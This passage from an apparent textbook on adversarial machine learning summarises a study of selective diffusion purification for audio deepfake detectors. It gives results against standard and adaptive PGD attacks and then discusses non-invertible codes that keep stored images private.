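If purification damages clean inputs, a defender can try to purify only the attacked ones. Kayhan and Yan did this for detectors of computer-generated speech in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026). The attacker alters a fake recording slightly so that the detector accepts it as real. Strong purification may remove the alteration, but it may also remove the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs, so the result could be intelligible but useless as evidence.

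Their method first purifies every recording lightly. Let $s(v)$ be the detector's score for how real recording $v$ sounds, and $\hat{v}$ the lightly purified copy. The defence computes

$$d = s(v) - s(\hat{v}).$$

A clean recording should score about the same before and after, but an attacked one tends to lose much of its score because the alteration is fragile. If $d$ is above a threshold set using clean recordings, the defence strongly purifies the recording. Otherwise, it passes the original to the detector.

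The table gives equal error rates for three detectors. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech, so lower is better. The attack is PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005 for waveforms scaled from −1 to 1, and the attacker does not know about the defence.

| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked | Res-TSSDNet, clean | Res-TSSDNet, attacked |
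|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 61.9% | 1.3% | 21.0% | 2.2% | 57.5% |
| Rounding the waveform | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% |
| DiffPure on everything | 4.1% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 4.5% | 26.3% |
| Selective purification | 1.8% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 19.4% |

Selective purification damaged clean recordings less than the other two defences did with every detector, and it also saved time. With AASIST, the light pass took 6.05 seconds and the strong pass 42.34. Clean recordings took 8.2 seconds on average because the defence flagged only 5.1% of them, while attacked recordings took 45.5 seconds. An attacker could exploit this difference by sending many recordings designed to trigger the strong pass.

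The adaptive attack included the light pass and the threshold. The defence then flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, down from over 90%, because the attacker kept $d$ just below the threshold. Error rates under attack rose to 25.0% for AASIST and 13.3% for RawGAT-ST, the two detectors tested. Applying DiffPure to every recording gave 26.7% and 14.2% respectively, and simple rounding gave 16.7% and 20.0%. Kayhan and Yan used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, a method that had badly underestimated the weakness of diffusion purifiers for images. A better attack would probably raise the error rates of both diffusion defences. The selective defence also lets anything it fails to flag reach the detector unpurified.

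### Codes that nobody should read

Legibility can also be a drawback. A hospital may want a classifier to work on scans without leaving readable copies on the server, and a door camera may need to recognise residents without keeping pictures of their faces. If an operator stores only a short code and deletes the original, a thief can't see the image just by opening the file. Reconstruction has the opposite effect, since it may turn a noisy picture of a face into a clear one.

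A code that looks meaningless to a person may still reveal a lot, as the readable digits recovered from PCA codes show. A useful code must also preserve the information the classifier uses, which in a medical system may be the diagnosis itself. An operator who wants privacy therefore has to test what an attacker can recover from the code, separately from testing whether the classifier withstands altered inputs.

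Encrypting the original picture protects it from thieves while letting authorised staff read it later. The case for a non-invertible code is stronger when nobody, including the operator, should be able to recover the picture, or when the classifier has to run on a machine that must never hold the original. Nobody can then review the picture later, even to find out why the classifier made a mistake.
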